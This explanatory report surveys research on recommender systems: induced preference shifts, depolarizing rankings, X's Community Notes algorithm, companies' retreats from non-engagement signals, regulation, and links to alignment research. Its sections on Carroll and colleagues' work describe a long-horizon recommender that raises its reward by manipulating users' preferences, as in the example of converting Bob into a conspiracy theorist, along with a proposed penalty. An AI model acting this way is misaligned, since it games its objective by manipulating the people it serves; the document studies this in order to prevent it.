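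The method also matters. A platform can move insults down for everyone, whatever effect this has on each reader. It could also predict which post would soften a particular reader's views and show her that one. Stray expects that platforms may eventually build models that make such predictions, which he calls "kind of a scary thought". He also thinks they may need to measure polarization just to stop their algorithms from learning that conflict attracts attention. That use is easier to defend, since it limits harm that the system would otherwise cause, but it requires the company to know what people's attitudes would have been without its system.

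### Making users easier to satisfy

A recommender can change people's preferences without anyone intending it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, consider systems that maximise engagement over a long period, usually through reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Some tastes are easier to serve, because the platform has more content for them or people who hold them respond more strongly. A system that optimises over a long enough period can therefore increase engagement by moving users towards those tastes.

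Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, express the problem this way, in slightly simplified notation:

total reward = Σₜ R(θₜ, aₜ)

Here aₜ is what the system does at step t, θₜ is the user's state of mind at that step, and R is how the user in that state rates the action. The system can raise the total by finding better actions or by changing the user's state of mind.

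In one example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob rates the first conspiracy theory −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. If leaving him alone scores 0, showing him conspiracy theories scores a total of −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so any system that plans three or more steps ahead will convert him. Replacing clicks with satisfaction surveys would not remove this incentive, because the converted Bob would be answering the surveys. A system that planned only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, but it would have no incentive to avoid clickbait, which gets clicks immediately and loses users' trust only later.

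The 2022 paper proposes that companies estimate such shifts before releasing a new ranking. They would train a model on records of the lists people saw and the items they chose, use it to infer people's preferences, and simulate how those preferences would change with the new ranking. They would then compare the simulated changes with two baselines. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences the user would develop with random recommendations, which Carroll and colleagues call "natural preference shifts". The new objective has three parts:

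objective = E(current) + ν₁ × E(initial) + ν₂ × E(natural)

Each E is the value of the chosen items according to one set of preferences, and ν₁ and ν₂ are weights. Suppose both weights are 1 and random recommendations would not have changed Bob's views. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, each further conspiracy item he is shown scores 100 − 100 − 100 = −100, so converting him is never worthwhile.

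Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users, with these results:

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term system satisfied users' changed preferences but served their earlier ones badly. The penalty largely prevented this. A version trained only on the learned model of users scored almost as well, at 15.52, so a company might not need to experiment on real people during training. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, which the researchers describe as slight. They set up the simulation so that a long-term system would gain from changing preferences, so the test shows that the penalty can work where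 the problem exists, but not how common the problem is on real platforms. The researchers say nobody has measured that.

The choice of baseline is also debatable. Random recommendations still come from the platform's posts. If most of those posts are hostile, the "natural" shift may be towards hostility, and the penalty would count against a ranking that made people less hostile. Carroll and colleagues accept that their baselines do not cover every harmless change, so the penalty will sometimes count against a safe ranking.

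### Would people endorse the change?

Some people want their preferences to change. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), Ashton and Franklin write that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that gradually changed his taste would help him, but a penalty on induced preference shifts would discourage it. Ashton and Franklin argue that a causal analysis can show that the recommender changed someone's taste, but not whether the change was welcome. To learn that, the system has to learn the person's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences.

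People also care how their preferences change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), an earlier paper by the same two researchers and two colleagues, called these concerns "preference-change preferences". The woman with the wedding photographs might be glad to grow less hostile by talking to a neighbour from the other party, but resent a feed that did it by hiding the party's worst supporters. Ashton and Franklin hold that people can be manipulated even when they know how the manipulation works, so telling her about the feed might not solve the problem.

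Ashton and Franklin propose, but did not test, asking for consent before showing people something that is likely to change them, much as film ratings warn viewers in advance. They admit that a recommender could respond by changing people's meta-preferences first. The proposal is also hard to put into practice because nobody can yet tell an individual how a ranking will change her. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, for example, estimated an average change of 1.5 points across thousands of people.

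It is also unclear which version of a person should give consent. The 2024 paper compares eight objectives that answer this differently and finds a flaw in each. Leaving the decision to the initial self may lock people into views they would have outgrown, but if the final self decides, the system is allowed to do anything that leaves people pleased with the outcome. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if every version of the person would like it at least as much as having the system do nothing, and in Bob's case the only policy that qualifies is doing nothing.

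A depolarizing feed can have the same structure as Bob's case. A committed partisan may regard warmth towards the other side as a betrayal, yet be glad of it once she feels it. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story about the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. Distinguishing reconciliation from indoctrination therefore requires an argument about whether the hostility was bad in the first place, which the mathematics cannot provide.

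### Is less hostility a proper goal?

In *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize*, Stray (2021) aims to make conflict less destructive, not to produce agreement. He takes this goal, called "conflict transformation", from professional peacebuilders, who treat conflict as a normal part of social change. He and two co-authors develop the idea in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media*. They distinguish disagreement about issues, which may be healthy, from affective polarization, which can make violence more likely.

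They draw partly on agonism, a strand of democratic theory associated with the philosopher Chantal Mouffe. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* contrasts agonism with liberal and deliberative theories, which ask how citizens can resolve disagreements rationally. Agonists think conflict is permanent and want to make it productive. In Mouffe's terms, opponents should be "adversaries" who recognise each other's right to fight for their position, rather than enemies to destroy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and his co-author also say that bridging doesn't mean removing conflict or making everyone alike. So Clyde and the people he criticises all want to preserve dissent.

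They may still disagree about what a ranker would do in practice. One of the two rankers that significantly reduced polarization in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge subtracted points for moral outrage and alienation. It could therefore demote an angry post about police violence even if the post demonised nobody. The feeling thermometer has a similar weakness, because a reader who has learned to respect her opponents and one who has stopped caring about politics can give the same ratings. In the trial, people seemed to warm slightly to the other side and cool slightly towards their own, which would fit either growing respect or waning interest in politics.

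Hendrix also objected that worrying about polarization may distract from racial injustice and attacks on democracy. Stray replied that a society needs both justice and peace. The essay on polarization and violence adds that platforms cannot judge which movements are in the right, should not have the power to do so, and should reward constructive methods, whoever uses them. This is fair as a rule about methods, but it may not affect everyone equally, since people with a serious grievance have more reason to be angry than people who are content.

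*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues' account of their experiment on X, justifies moving posts down because they violate "shared democratic values". If users share a value, a platform that promotes it is not imposing someone else's. This argument seems right for opposition to political violence. It is less convincing for partisan animosity, which the researchers also counted as a violation, because many people think the other party deserves their contempt.

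The main reason given publicly for reducing such contempt is that it may endanger democracy. Stray and colleagues give this reason in their paper on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, but acknowledge in a footnote that other scholars have found limited evidence for it, citing a 2023 article by Broockman, Kalla and Westwood, *Does affective polarization undermine democratic norms or accountability? Maybe not*. The ranking experiments don't settle the dispute. Jia and colleagues reduced animosity without changing support for undemocratic practices, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced polarization without a significant effect on support for partisan violence. These results fit the view that warmer feelings do little for democratic norms, but the changes in feeling were so small or brief that the experiments could easily have missed a small resulting change in support for undemocratic practices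 or violence.

If Broockman, Kalla and Westwood are right, the case for changing people's feelings without asking them is much weaker. People would still have private reasons to want less hostility; Stray mentions divided families and people who are afraid to say what they think. But those people could choose a calmer feed for themselves.

### Consent, deliberation and law

A platform could legitimately influence a user most strongly if she consented. She could ask for a feed that made her less angry about politics, as she might hire a coach to change her habits, but she would also need a way to stop. In another example from the 2024 paper, Alice tells an AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later orders it to get her fast food. Her consent doesn't settle which instruction the assistant should obey. Consent also gives a platform no authority over people who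 have not agreed. The most hostile users, whose posts may do the most harm to others, are probably the least likely to ask for help.

Public deliberation could justify a default for everyone. An assembly chosen by lottery might decide, for example, that a platform should move personal insults down, publish its reasons and let users opt out. Stray and his co-authors similarly recommend, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, public guidelines on designing platforms for societies in conflict. Clyde's complaint would still apply in part, because most users would not have served on the assembly. That is true of most democratic decisions, though, and an opt-out gives dissenters more freedom than they have under most laws. Deciding which public should choose the default is harder. Stray notes that conflict in Azerbaijan looks very different from conflict in the United States, so one assembly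 could hardly choose for both.

Only law can bind a company that ignores both its users and any assembly. *Disincentivizing Polarization in Social Networks* (2023) discusses a proposal by Celis and colleagues that a regulator set upper and lower limits on how often a feed shows each type of content, so that nobody sees only one type. The paper objects that nobody knows how the limits for fashion should compare with those for world events, and that it may make no sense to force a subject on users if none of them wants it. According to the R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms*, many attempts to regulate ranking in the United States raise serious free-speech concerns under the First Amendment.

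A further problem with a law requiring feeds to reduce hostility between parties is that one of those parties is usually in government, so the state would be ordering companies to make the opposition's supporters feel warmer towards the government. Laws against particular kinds of manipulation are easier to justify (Ashton and Franklin cite the European Union's AI Act as an example), and so are laws that require disclosure. Stray suggests that when a company changes its ranking, it should publish something like court proceedings, setting out its aims, the data it had and the reasons for its decision. Users and assemblies would need much the same information to approve or reject a ranking.

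## What have technology companies adopted, and what have they dropped?

Stray thinks companies should publish the reasons for ranking changes, but they rarely do, so the evidence about what they have adopted is uneven. The evidence is strongest when a company runs a feature on its product and releases results that outsiders can check. A company's statement alone is weaker evidence, because it may describe a test, a goal or one minor term in a long ranking formula. Former employees and leaked documents can reveal what a company would rather not announce, though usually from one team's point of view.

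By that standard, the field's clearest success is X's use of bridging to choose Community Notes. Volunteers write these corrections and rate one another's notes, and X publishes the notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree.

### How Community Notes finds agreement

Twitter started the system in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, and at first published any note with at least 84% helpful ratings. A large group with one political outlook could reach that figure on its own. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, a paper by Twitter employees, describe the replacement, which predicts each rating with this formula:

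predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

An actual rating is 1 for helpful and 0 for not helpful. In the formula, μ is how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and iᵤ is how much more or less lenient user u is than the rest. The terms fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoints of the user and the note. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for whose side it favours and how lenient its raters are. The program publishes a note if iₙ is at least 0.40.

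The program adjusts all these numbers to bring its predictions as close as possible to the actual ratings. It has no data on anyone's politics, so it infers viewpoints only from who agrees with whom.

Suppose two volunteers write notes under the accusation against the mayor. Each rater either supports (a viewpoint of +1) or opposes (−1) the mayor. All raters are equally lenient, and μ is 0.2.

| | Note A | Note B |
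|---|---|---|
| Supporters who found it helpful | 17 of 17 | 7 of 10 |
| Opponents who found it helpful | 0 of 3 | 7 of 10 |
| Helpful ratings overall | 85% | 70% |
| Note's viewpoint, fₙ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness, iₙ | 0.3 | 0.5 |

For note A, the formula predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for supporters and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for opponents, which matches their ratings exactly. The new rule rejects note A and publishes note B, the reverse of what the old rule would have done.

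The example leaves out a penalty that keeps all the numbers small. The program needs this penalty because half of the pilot's notes had four ratings or fewer. The penalty on helpfulness and leniency is five times the penalty on viewpoints. The program therefore attributes ratings to viewpoints where it can, and gives a note a high score only if viewpoints can't explain its popularity. Wojcik and colleagues chose this cautious approach because they thought publishing a bad note was worse than missing a good one.

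The program also runs twice. After the first run, it drops raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, and people who wrote too many unhelpful notes. In the pilot, these filters removed about half of the raters. They protect the system from careless and malicious users, but they could exclude people with unusual views, whose agreement would be especially informative.

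A single number for viewpoint may also describe a society badly. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026), the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, warned about countries divided by religion, language and caste as well as party. The program finds whichever split best explains the ratings, and in one expert's example that could be the raters' opinion of a football star. It might then publish a note that the star's fans and critics both like but a religious minority considers false.

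### Good notes, too late

Twitter tested the new formula in surveys before relying on it. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the new formula were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the old rule, the reduction was 22%. In a larger survey the next April, the new formula's reduction was 26%. Republicans, who tend to distrust labels from technology companies, found its notes more helpful than the old rule's by about ten percentage points. In a later A/B test, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts the notes were attached to.

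Outsiders could check the effect because X publishes data on the notes. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) followed 40,078 posts for which someone had proposed a note in spring 2023. For each of the 6,757 posts that received a published note, the study built a "synthetic control" from other posts with a similar history to estimate what would have happened without the note. After the note appeared, posts received 46.1% fewer reposts and 44.1% fewer likes than estimated.

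Over a post's whole life, however, the note cut reposts by only 11.6%, preventing 259 of the 2,234 that the average post would otherwise have had. If those 259 were 46.1% of the reposts still to come, about three quarters of the 2,234 had already happened when the note appeared. The estimate assumes that posts whose notes never reached the threshold are a fair comparison for posts whose notes did, and other researchers have reached different results. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites one group that first reported a 61% reduction in the spread of misleading posts and later found no effect on engagement.

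Most notes never appear. The Oversight Board cites research in which 8.3% of the notes proposed on X reached "helpful" status, after an average of 26 hours. In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, looked at 189 posts on X containing false claims about the American midterm elections. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026), 13 of them had a note. NewsGuard chose posts that matched claims it had already debunked, so the figure is weak evidence about other subjects. But one would expect the formula to work poorly on partisan claims, since it requires opponents to agree. The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match* also mentions research suggesting that if 5–20% of raters act in bad faith, they can suppress helpful notes they target.

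### From X to Meta and TikTok

Meta announced on 7 January 2025 that it would end professional fact-checking in the United States and introduce its own community notes, which it built with X's open-source algorithm. TikTok followed with a similar feature called Footnotes. TikTok wrote its own bridging algorithm and kept its fact-checkers, according to Engadget's *TikTok is adding Footnotes, its take on Community Notes*. The Oversight Board's co-chair says in Jahangir (2026), *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*, that YouTube has also moved towards crowdsourced context.

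Bridging has therefore become an industry practice for choosing notes, but these companies have not adopted it as an objective for the feed. A note on Facebook or TikTok has no effect on where the post appears. Under Meta's old programme, a post that fact-checkers rated false could move down the feed and drop out of recommendations. In the United States, Meta adopted a bridging algorithm and removed this non-engagement signal from its ranking in the same decision.

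The replacement has been small so far. Meta published about 900 notes in its first six months, roughly 6% of those proposed. Over a similar period, it labelled 35 million Facebook posts in the European Union. Fact-checkers often compare the two figures, which exaggerates the gap because Meta can apply one fact-check to thousands of copies of a claim, but the difference is still large after a generous allowance for copies. Mündges (2026), writing on behalf of fact-checkers in *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation*, adds that notes on X are twice as likely to win agreement if they link to a professional fact-check. Cutting fact-checking funds could therefore weaken the notes too.

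### Pinterest's two sets of measures

Pinterest has promoted non-engagement signals more openly than any other large platform. Two of its employees helped write Cunningham and colleagues' summary of what the industry knew about these signals. The company also worked with the University of California, Berkeley and the Integrity Institute, a group of trust-and-safety professionals, on a field guide for other platforms. Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals* says the guide covers tuning a feed for emotional well-being and using generative AI to judge quality. The guide is meant to inform companies' decisions rather than prescribe them.

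Pinterest has built some of this into its product. People can tell it which body types, hair patterns and skin tones they want to see, and the ranking can favour matching images. Someone with tightly curled hair who searches for a haircut no longer has to rely on the system to infer their hair type from clicks. Pinterest also adjusts the mix of subjects in a whole feed after scoring individual images. Social Media Today reports that the company describes this diversity as key to engagement, so it is not evidence that Pinterest would accept a loss for the sake of a value.

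Pinterest's public claims go further. In *A better internet is possible*, on its site for businesses, the company argues that well-being must be the industry's business model and that algorithms should optimise for "positive mental health outcomes". As proof that this is possible, it cites a study with Berkeley's Greater Good Science Center on how ten minutes a day on Pinterest affected young people's mental health. But the study tested the effect of using Pinterest, not the effect of its ranking, so even a good result would not show that non-engagement signals had produced it or that another ranking would have done worse.

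Pinterest's engineering papers show that its ranking teams look for increases in engagement. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a model that predicts whether people will come back to an image they have saved. In an A/B test, the model raised saves by 0.94%, time in the app by 0.39% and active users by 0.1%. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) evaluates a newer method by "successful sessions", time spent, and daily, weekly and monthly users.

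A saved image that someone returns to is a better sign of value than a click. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had likewise found that deliberate actions such as bookmarking mattered more for retention. But these tests measure use, so they are evidence only that Pinterest has moved to more deliberate forms of engagement. Pinterest promises more than that in its statement about mental health.

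Other companies have made smaller changes. LinkedIn says it predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice" and uses the prediction in its ranking. Leaked documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues describe a 2022 test in which Facebook predicted dislike from small gestures such as closing a post. Adding this prediction to the ranking increased "worth your time" answers by 3.3% and cut the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" by 8–10%. In December 2025 Instagram introduced a page called "Your Algorithm", where people can see and change the topics that the system predicts they like. Users can influence the subjects of the videos they see this way, but they can't choose whether the ranking optimizes for their attention or their well-being.

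### Twitter before and after Musk

Twitter set out to measure something like a social value three years before the 2021 agenda paper. In March 2018, Jack Dorsey, then its chief executive, said the company would track the "health" of public conversation and asked outside researchers to propose metrics. Early candidates included how far people agreed on the facts and how open they were to different opinions.

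The ranking weights that Twitter published in 2023 do not include a health measure, though the release omitted many parameters, so one could have existed elsewhere in the system. NYU CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, a commentary on the published code, describes a score built from likes, reposts and above all replies. A reply that the post's author answered counted 75 times as much as a repost.

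Twitter also had a team for machine-learning ethics, transparency and accountability, which studied the company's algorithms. In 2021 its researchers published evidence that the ranked timeline amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in six of the seven countries studied. On 4 November 2022, a week after Elon Musk completed his purchase, Twitter laid off about half its workforce, and former members of the team said that nearly all of them had lost their jobs. The company lost people who could check its ranking for unintended effects and publish what they found, though this does not show that the ranking itself changed that week.

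Musk later replaced the ranking model. He said that X's algorithm had been "purely AI" since November 2025, according to Social Media Today. X published code for the new system on 20 January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that the system's transformer comes from Grok-1, a language model by Musk's company xAI, and that the system uses no hand-engineered features. The old system had hundreds, according to *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*.

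X borrowed only Grok's architecture for its recommender. The model still predicts what users will do, and people still choose the weights. Unlike the chatbots in the experiments that ranked posts by stated values, it does not read each post and judge its merits. X's later attempt to reduce ragebait also relied on changing a weight. In the 2023 code a like had half the weight of a repost, and Antipov found the same ratio in August 2026. So the switch to Grok changed how X estimates engagement much more than it changed what X treats as valuable.

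### Meta's reversals

Meta dissolved its Responsible AI team in November 2023, according to The Information, and moved most of its members to generative AI work. The team had worked on fairness and safety across Meta's AI systems, so its end is weak evidence about the feed in particular.

In January 2025, Meta said it would end fact-checking in the United States and again rank political posts from accounts people follow like other posts, using signals such as likes and views. Since 2021, it had given predicted comments and shares less weight on political posts. Meta still removes misinformation that is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with elections, according to its *Community Notes PAO*.

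### The end of the Perspective API

The last withdrawal affects researchers and publishers more than it affects any one feed. Jigsaw is closing the free Perspective API at the end of 2026 and stopped accepting new users in February. At its peak, the service handled 500 million requests a day. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it.

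They also argue that Perspective never deserved its role as a standard. Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Yet when Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts, people used Facebook less, so the same comment may drive one reader away and draw another in. Perspective scored each text without its context, ignored everything after the first 501 characters, and changed without notice. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, it labelled 49% fewer of them toxic. An experimenter who used Perspective to rank a feed for several months could not have been sure that the ranker stayed the same.

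Jigsaw's explanation is that AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool has fallen. That is plausible, since language models can now do the same job. But commercial models cost money and change without warning, so researchers who switch to them may have the same trouble repeating old results. Hartmann and colleagues want research institutions to own and govern such tools. They have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that others can at least compare a successor's scores with them.

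### Why did companies retreat?

Twitter's change of ownership does not fully explain what happened to its ethics team. Musk was cutting costs throughout the company, so the team may have been laid off without anyone judging its work. He also kept the bridging system, Community Notes. Twitter expanded it worldwide in December 2022, six weeks after the sale, although the company's own test had shown that notes reduced likes and retweets. Perhaps Twitter tolerated that loss because few posts ever receive a note.

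Meta had no change of owner. Its announcement came two weeks before Donald Trump's second term began, and Mark Zuckerberg said that fact-checking had led to "too much censorship", a charge Republicans had made for years. Mündges sees a wider shift in companies' priorities after the 2024 election. The timing alone can't prove political pressure, because Zuckerberg may have held this opinion anyway, but Meta made the change only in the United States at first, which is some evidence of it. Meta renewed contracts with fact-checkers elsewhere for 2026, though with less money, and The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* reports that it began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries only in September 2026. If Meta had concluded that fact-checking did not work, it would have had little reason to keep paying for it in Europe.

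Companies do not seem to have dropped programmes because the evidence of benefit was weak, although that would have been a reasonable ground. Most ranking changes have had tiny or undetectable effects on well-being. Meta told the Oversight Board in late 2025 that it had only "limited data" from Community Notes in the United States, many months after it had ended third-party fact-checking there, and it did not ask the Board to compare the two.

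Lost engagement is a better explanation for what companies never tried than for what they dropped. Twitter, Meta and Jigsaw did not mention it in any of their announcements. It may have influenced Meta's decision on political posts, since such posts attract comments, but the change would have suited political motives as well as commercial ones. The prospect of losing engagement probably matters earlier, when a team decides whether to propose a new ranking, but those decisions leave no public record.

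### What the law requires of a ranking

Companies kept voluntary measures only as long as they wanted to, which makes legal duties more important. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must also offer a feed not based on profiling, assess risks such as those to elections and mental health, and reduce them, if necessary by changing the recommender.

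The risk duties come closest to the research agenda, because they require a company to assess how its ranking affects people. But the Act doesn't specify which objective should replace engagement, and a company can respond to a risk with a warning label or a screen-time reminder. The alternative feed may reach few people, since between 1% and 10% of Twitter users opted out of the algorithmic timeline, according to a paper that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Jahangir reports that the Union's code of conduct on disinformation became part of the Act in July 2025 and now requires annual audits. Several large platforms had already withdrawn from the code's fact-checking commitments, however, so auditors can check only the commitments those platforms kept.

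New York and California passed blunter laws in 2024, restricting "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. Broadly, the laws define such a feed by its use of data about the user, whatever its purpose. They could therefore restrict a feed that ranks posts by how worthwhile a teenager would find them next week as well as one that maximises viewing time, while allowing a chronological feed. This rule is easy to enforce and may suit children well, but it gives companies no reason to build a better personalised ranking. Chronological feeds also showed adults on Facebook more political and untrustworthy posts when Guess and colleagues tested them. NetChoice, an industry association, has challenged the California law in court on free-speech grounds.

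In March 2026 Meta lost two jury trials over product design within days of each other. *Participation Trophies and Million-Dollar Verdicts* contrasts these cases with the long argument over online censorship, because they concerned how Meta had built its product and whether users were safe, not which opinions it had allowed. A company can defend a decision about a particular post as speech, but autoplay or an endless feed is harder to defend that way. A verdict makes some harms expensive but does not specify what a feed should optimize for, so a company might respond by changing notifications or age checks without changing the ranking score.

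Litigation has also made internal company evidence public. A suit by Massachusetts quoted a 2021 Meta document about a feature that hid the number of likes on posts. The document reported that 0.72% of users turned the feature on when it was off by default, while 35% left it on when Meta turned it on for them. A court order or settlement that changed a default could therefore affect far more people than one that added more optional settings.

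## What did AI alignment research borrow from this work?

In the first documented borrowing between the two fields, recommender research drew on alignment research. In their 2021 agenda, Stray and colleagues adapted their definition of the recommender alignment problem from research on AI systems that act for a principal. They also borrowed two alignment techniques, inverse reward design and active reward learning. In inverse reward design, the machine infers which goals would have led a sensible designer to write the objective it was given, considering only the situations the designer had in mind. If several goals fit that objective but call for different behaviour in a new situation, the machine treats the designer's wishes as uncertain and acts cautiously.

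Suppose engineers design a recommender to maximise clicks after testing it only on news articles, where clicks may have tracked readers' interest fairly well. Inverse reward design would keep the recommender from treating clicks as an equally reliable measure for videos about self-harm, which the engineers never considered. Stray and colleagues thought the technique could limit how aggressively a recommender optimises its metrics and help to find combinations of metrics that match what designers intended, but they did not test either use. The idea probably reached them through Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who led the 2017 paper on inverse reward design and co-wrote the 2021 agenda.

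Recommender engineers still borrow from alignment research. Kuaishou, for example, uses direct preference optimisation to learn from questionnaires. Borrowing in the opposite direction is harder to establish. People who study how machines learn what humans want may reach similar conclusions independently, so similarity alone is not evidence of borrowing. Evidence includes a citation for a substantive point, a reused method or a researcher who worked in both fields.

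### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise the idea that an AI system should satisfy people's preferences. Many alignment methods infer those preferences from choices, using a formula like this one:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × U(choice))

Here U is the value the person expects from an option, and β is how reliably the person chooses the better one. Suppose someone picks prank videos three times as often as documentaries. If β is 1, a prank is worth about 1.1 units more to this person than a documentary. If β is −1, so that the person tends to choose what they value less, the same choices imply that the documentary is worth 1.1 units more. Few people choose this way, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that preferring simpler models of people isn't enough to rule it out, so the researcher has to assume something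 about how people make mistakes.

Their deeper objection is that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and revise those preferences as circumstances change. They therefore want each AI system to follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated. A good assistant, for instance, would respect its user's autonomy and refuse to help harm others.

They argue that developers already do something like this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots. Raters compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they choose. The raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, which may differ from whether they enjoy it. Most users might enjoy a chatbot that generates copyrighted stories, but a fair process might give copyright holders a veto.

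Negotiation could fail, as it did between the illustrator and the maker of AI art in the focus groups on fairness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people who disagree can often use separate systems, and that a system could follow norms people would hypothetically accept. They acknowledge that separate systems work poorly if one person's system harms others. Using hypothetical norms would require somebody to decide what people would have accepted.

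The paper has four authors, three of whom had worked on recommenders. Micah Carroll studied induced preference shifts, and Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin wrote about meta-preferences. The paper cites this work when it warns that a system optimising for someone's current preferences may manipulate them. It also thanks Stray and cites a 2022 essay he co-wrote on preferences in recommenders. These citations show that the paper drew on recommender research, but it does not cite the 2021 agenda. Its main argument draws on economics and philosophy, including Amartya Sen's and Martha Nussbaum's work on how people adapt their preferences to what is available.

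### A citation and a cautionary tale

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list the 2021 agenda in the references of *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025). They argue that an AI system can do exactly what its operator wants and still cause harm, because the operator's goals may conflict with other people's. They therefore want to align institutions as well as machines. Their leading example is a recommender whose user wants meaningful connection. The recommender records engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue, so information about what the user wanted is lost at each step.

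*Full-Stack Alignment* cites the agenda once, alongside three other works, for the claim that companies and governments have learned to exploit people under the guise of serving their preferences. This is an odd use of a paper that mostly describes companies' attempts to make recommenders serve better values. The reference also leaves out two of the agenda's authors, Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon, even though Vendrov is one of the citing paper's own 32 authors. His involvement is better evidence of a connection than the citation, but he is not one of the eight listed core contributors.

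These authors seem to have taken a cautionary tale from recommender research more than a method. They write that recommenders tuned for engagement can lead to extreme polarization and declines in mental health, and they include Milli and colleagues' Twitter audit among their sources. Their account is simpler and more alarming than the recommender research justifies. Neither the audit nor the longer experiments on live feeds support so strong a claim.

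Edelman and colleagues also criticise attempts to state values in ordinary text. If a developer tells a chatbot to "be helpful" and a student asks for answers to a take-home exam, the instruction does not settle whether helping means giving the answers, explaining the concepts or refusing. The researchers propose "thick models of value", which restrict what may count as a value and record how values relate to one another, but they admit that such models are still mostly theoretical.

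### How a moral graph works

One main example is a method from *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024). The paper defines a value as a set of things a person attends to when making a choice, provided that attending to them is part of living well and not just a means to an end. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might consider whether it allows an intimate conversation, which reflects a value, and whether it is open, which is a practical matter.

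Participants first choose a difficult question that someone might put to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice because she is considering an abortion. GPT-4 then interviews each participant about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If the participant offers a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 asks what good the rule protects, or what the person paid attention to when they made a similar choice. It condenses the answers into a "values card", which the participant can edit. The program merges cards that express the same value.

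To compare the values, GPT-4 writes short stories about people who move from one value to another. Each participant reads three stories and says whether the person in each became wiser. If a majority agrees, the program draws an arrow from the first value to the second. Each arrow applies to a particular context, such as advising someone in distress. The values and arrows together form the moral graph.

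The program ranks the values with PageRank, the algorithm Google developed for web pages. A value scores highly if other values have arrows to it, especially if those values score highly themselves. Suppose three values each have an arrow to "let her decide", which has a single arrow to "help her find an experienced mentor". With PageRank's usual settings, the mentor value scores 0.38, "let her decide" scores 0.34, and the other three score 0.09 each. The mentor value ranks first with only one incoming arrow because that arrow comes from a high-scoring value. Ranking values this way is reasonable only if people who consider B wiser than A, and C wiser than B, would also consider C wiser than A.

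Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. The median time taken was 15 minutes, and the participants together produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. Most participants (89%) thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. On the abortion question, people who had had or considered an abortion most often expressed a value the researchers called "informed autonomy". As more participants' judgements came in, this value rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in the order based on direct votes.

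The researchers take this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance, but one value in one scenario is weak evidence. GPT-4 also wrote the stories to make each change of value look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so some participants may have been agreeing with a persuasive story. Showing other people a story with the change reversed would have been a useful check. The researchers acknowledge that the model may introduce bias. They had not yet trained a chatbot on the graph.

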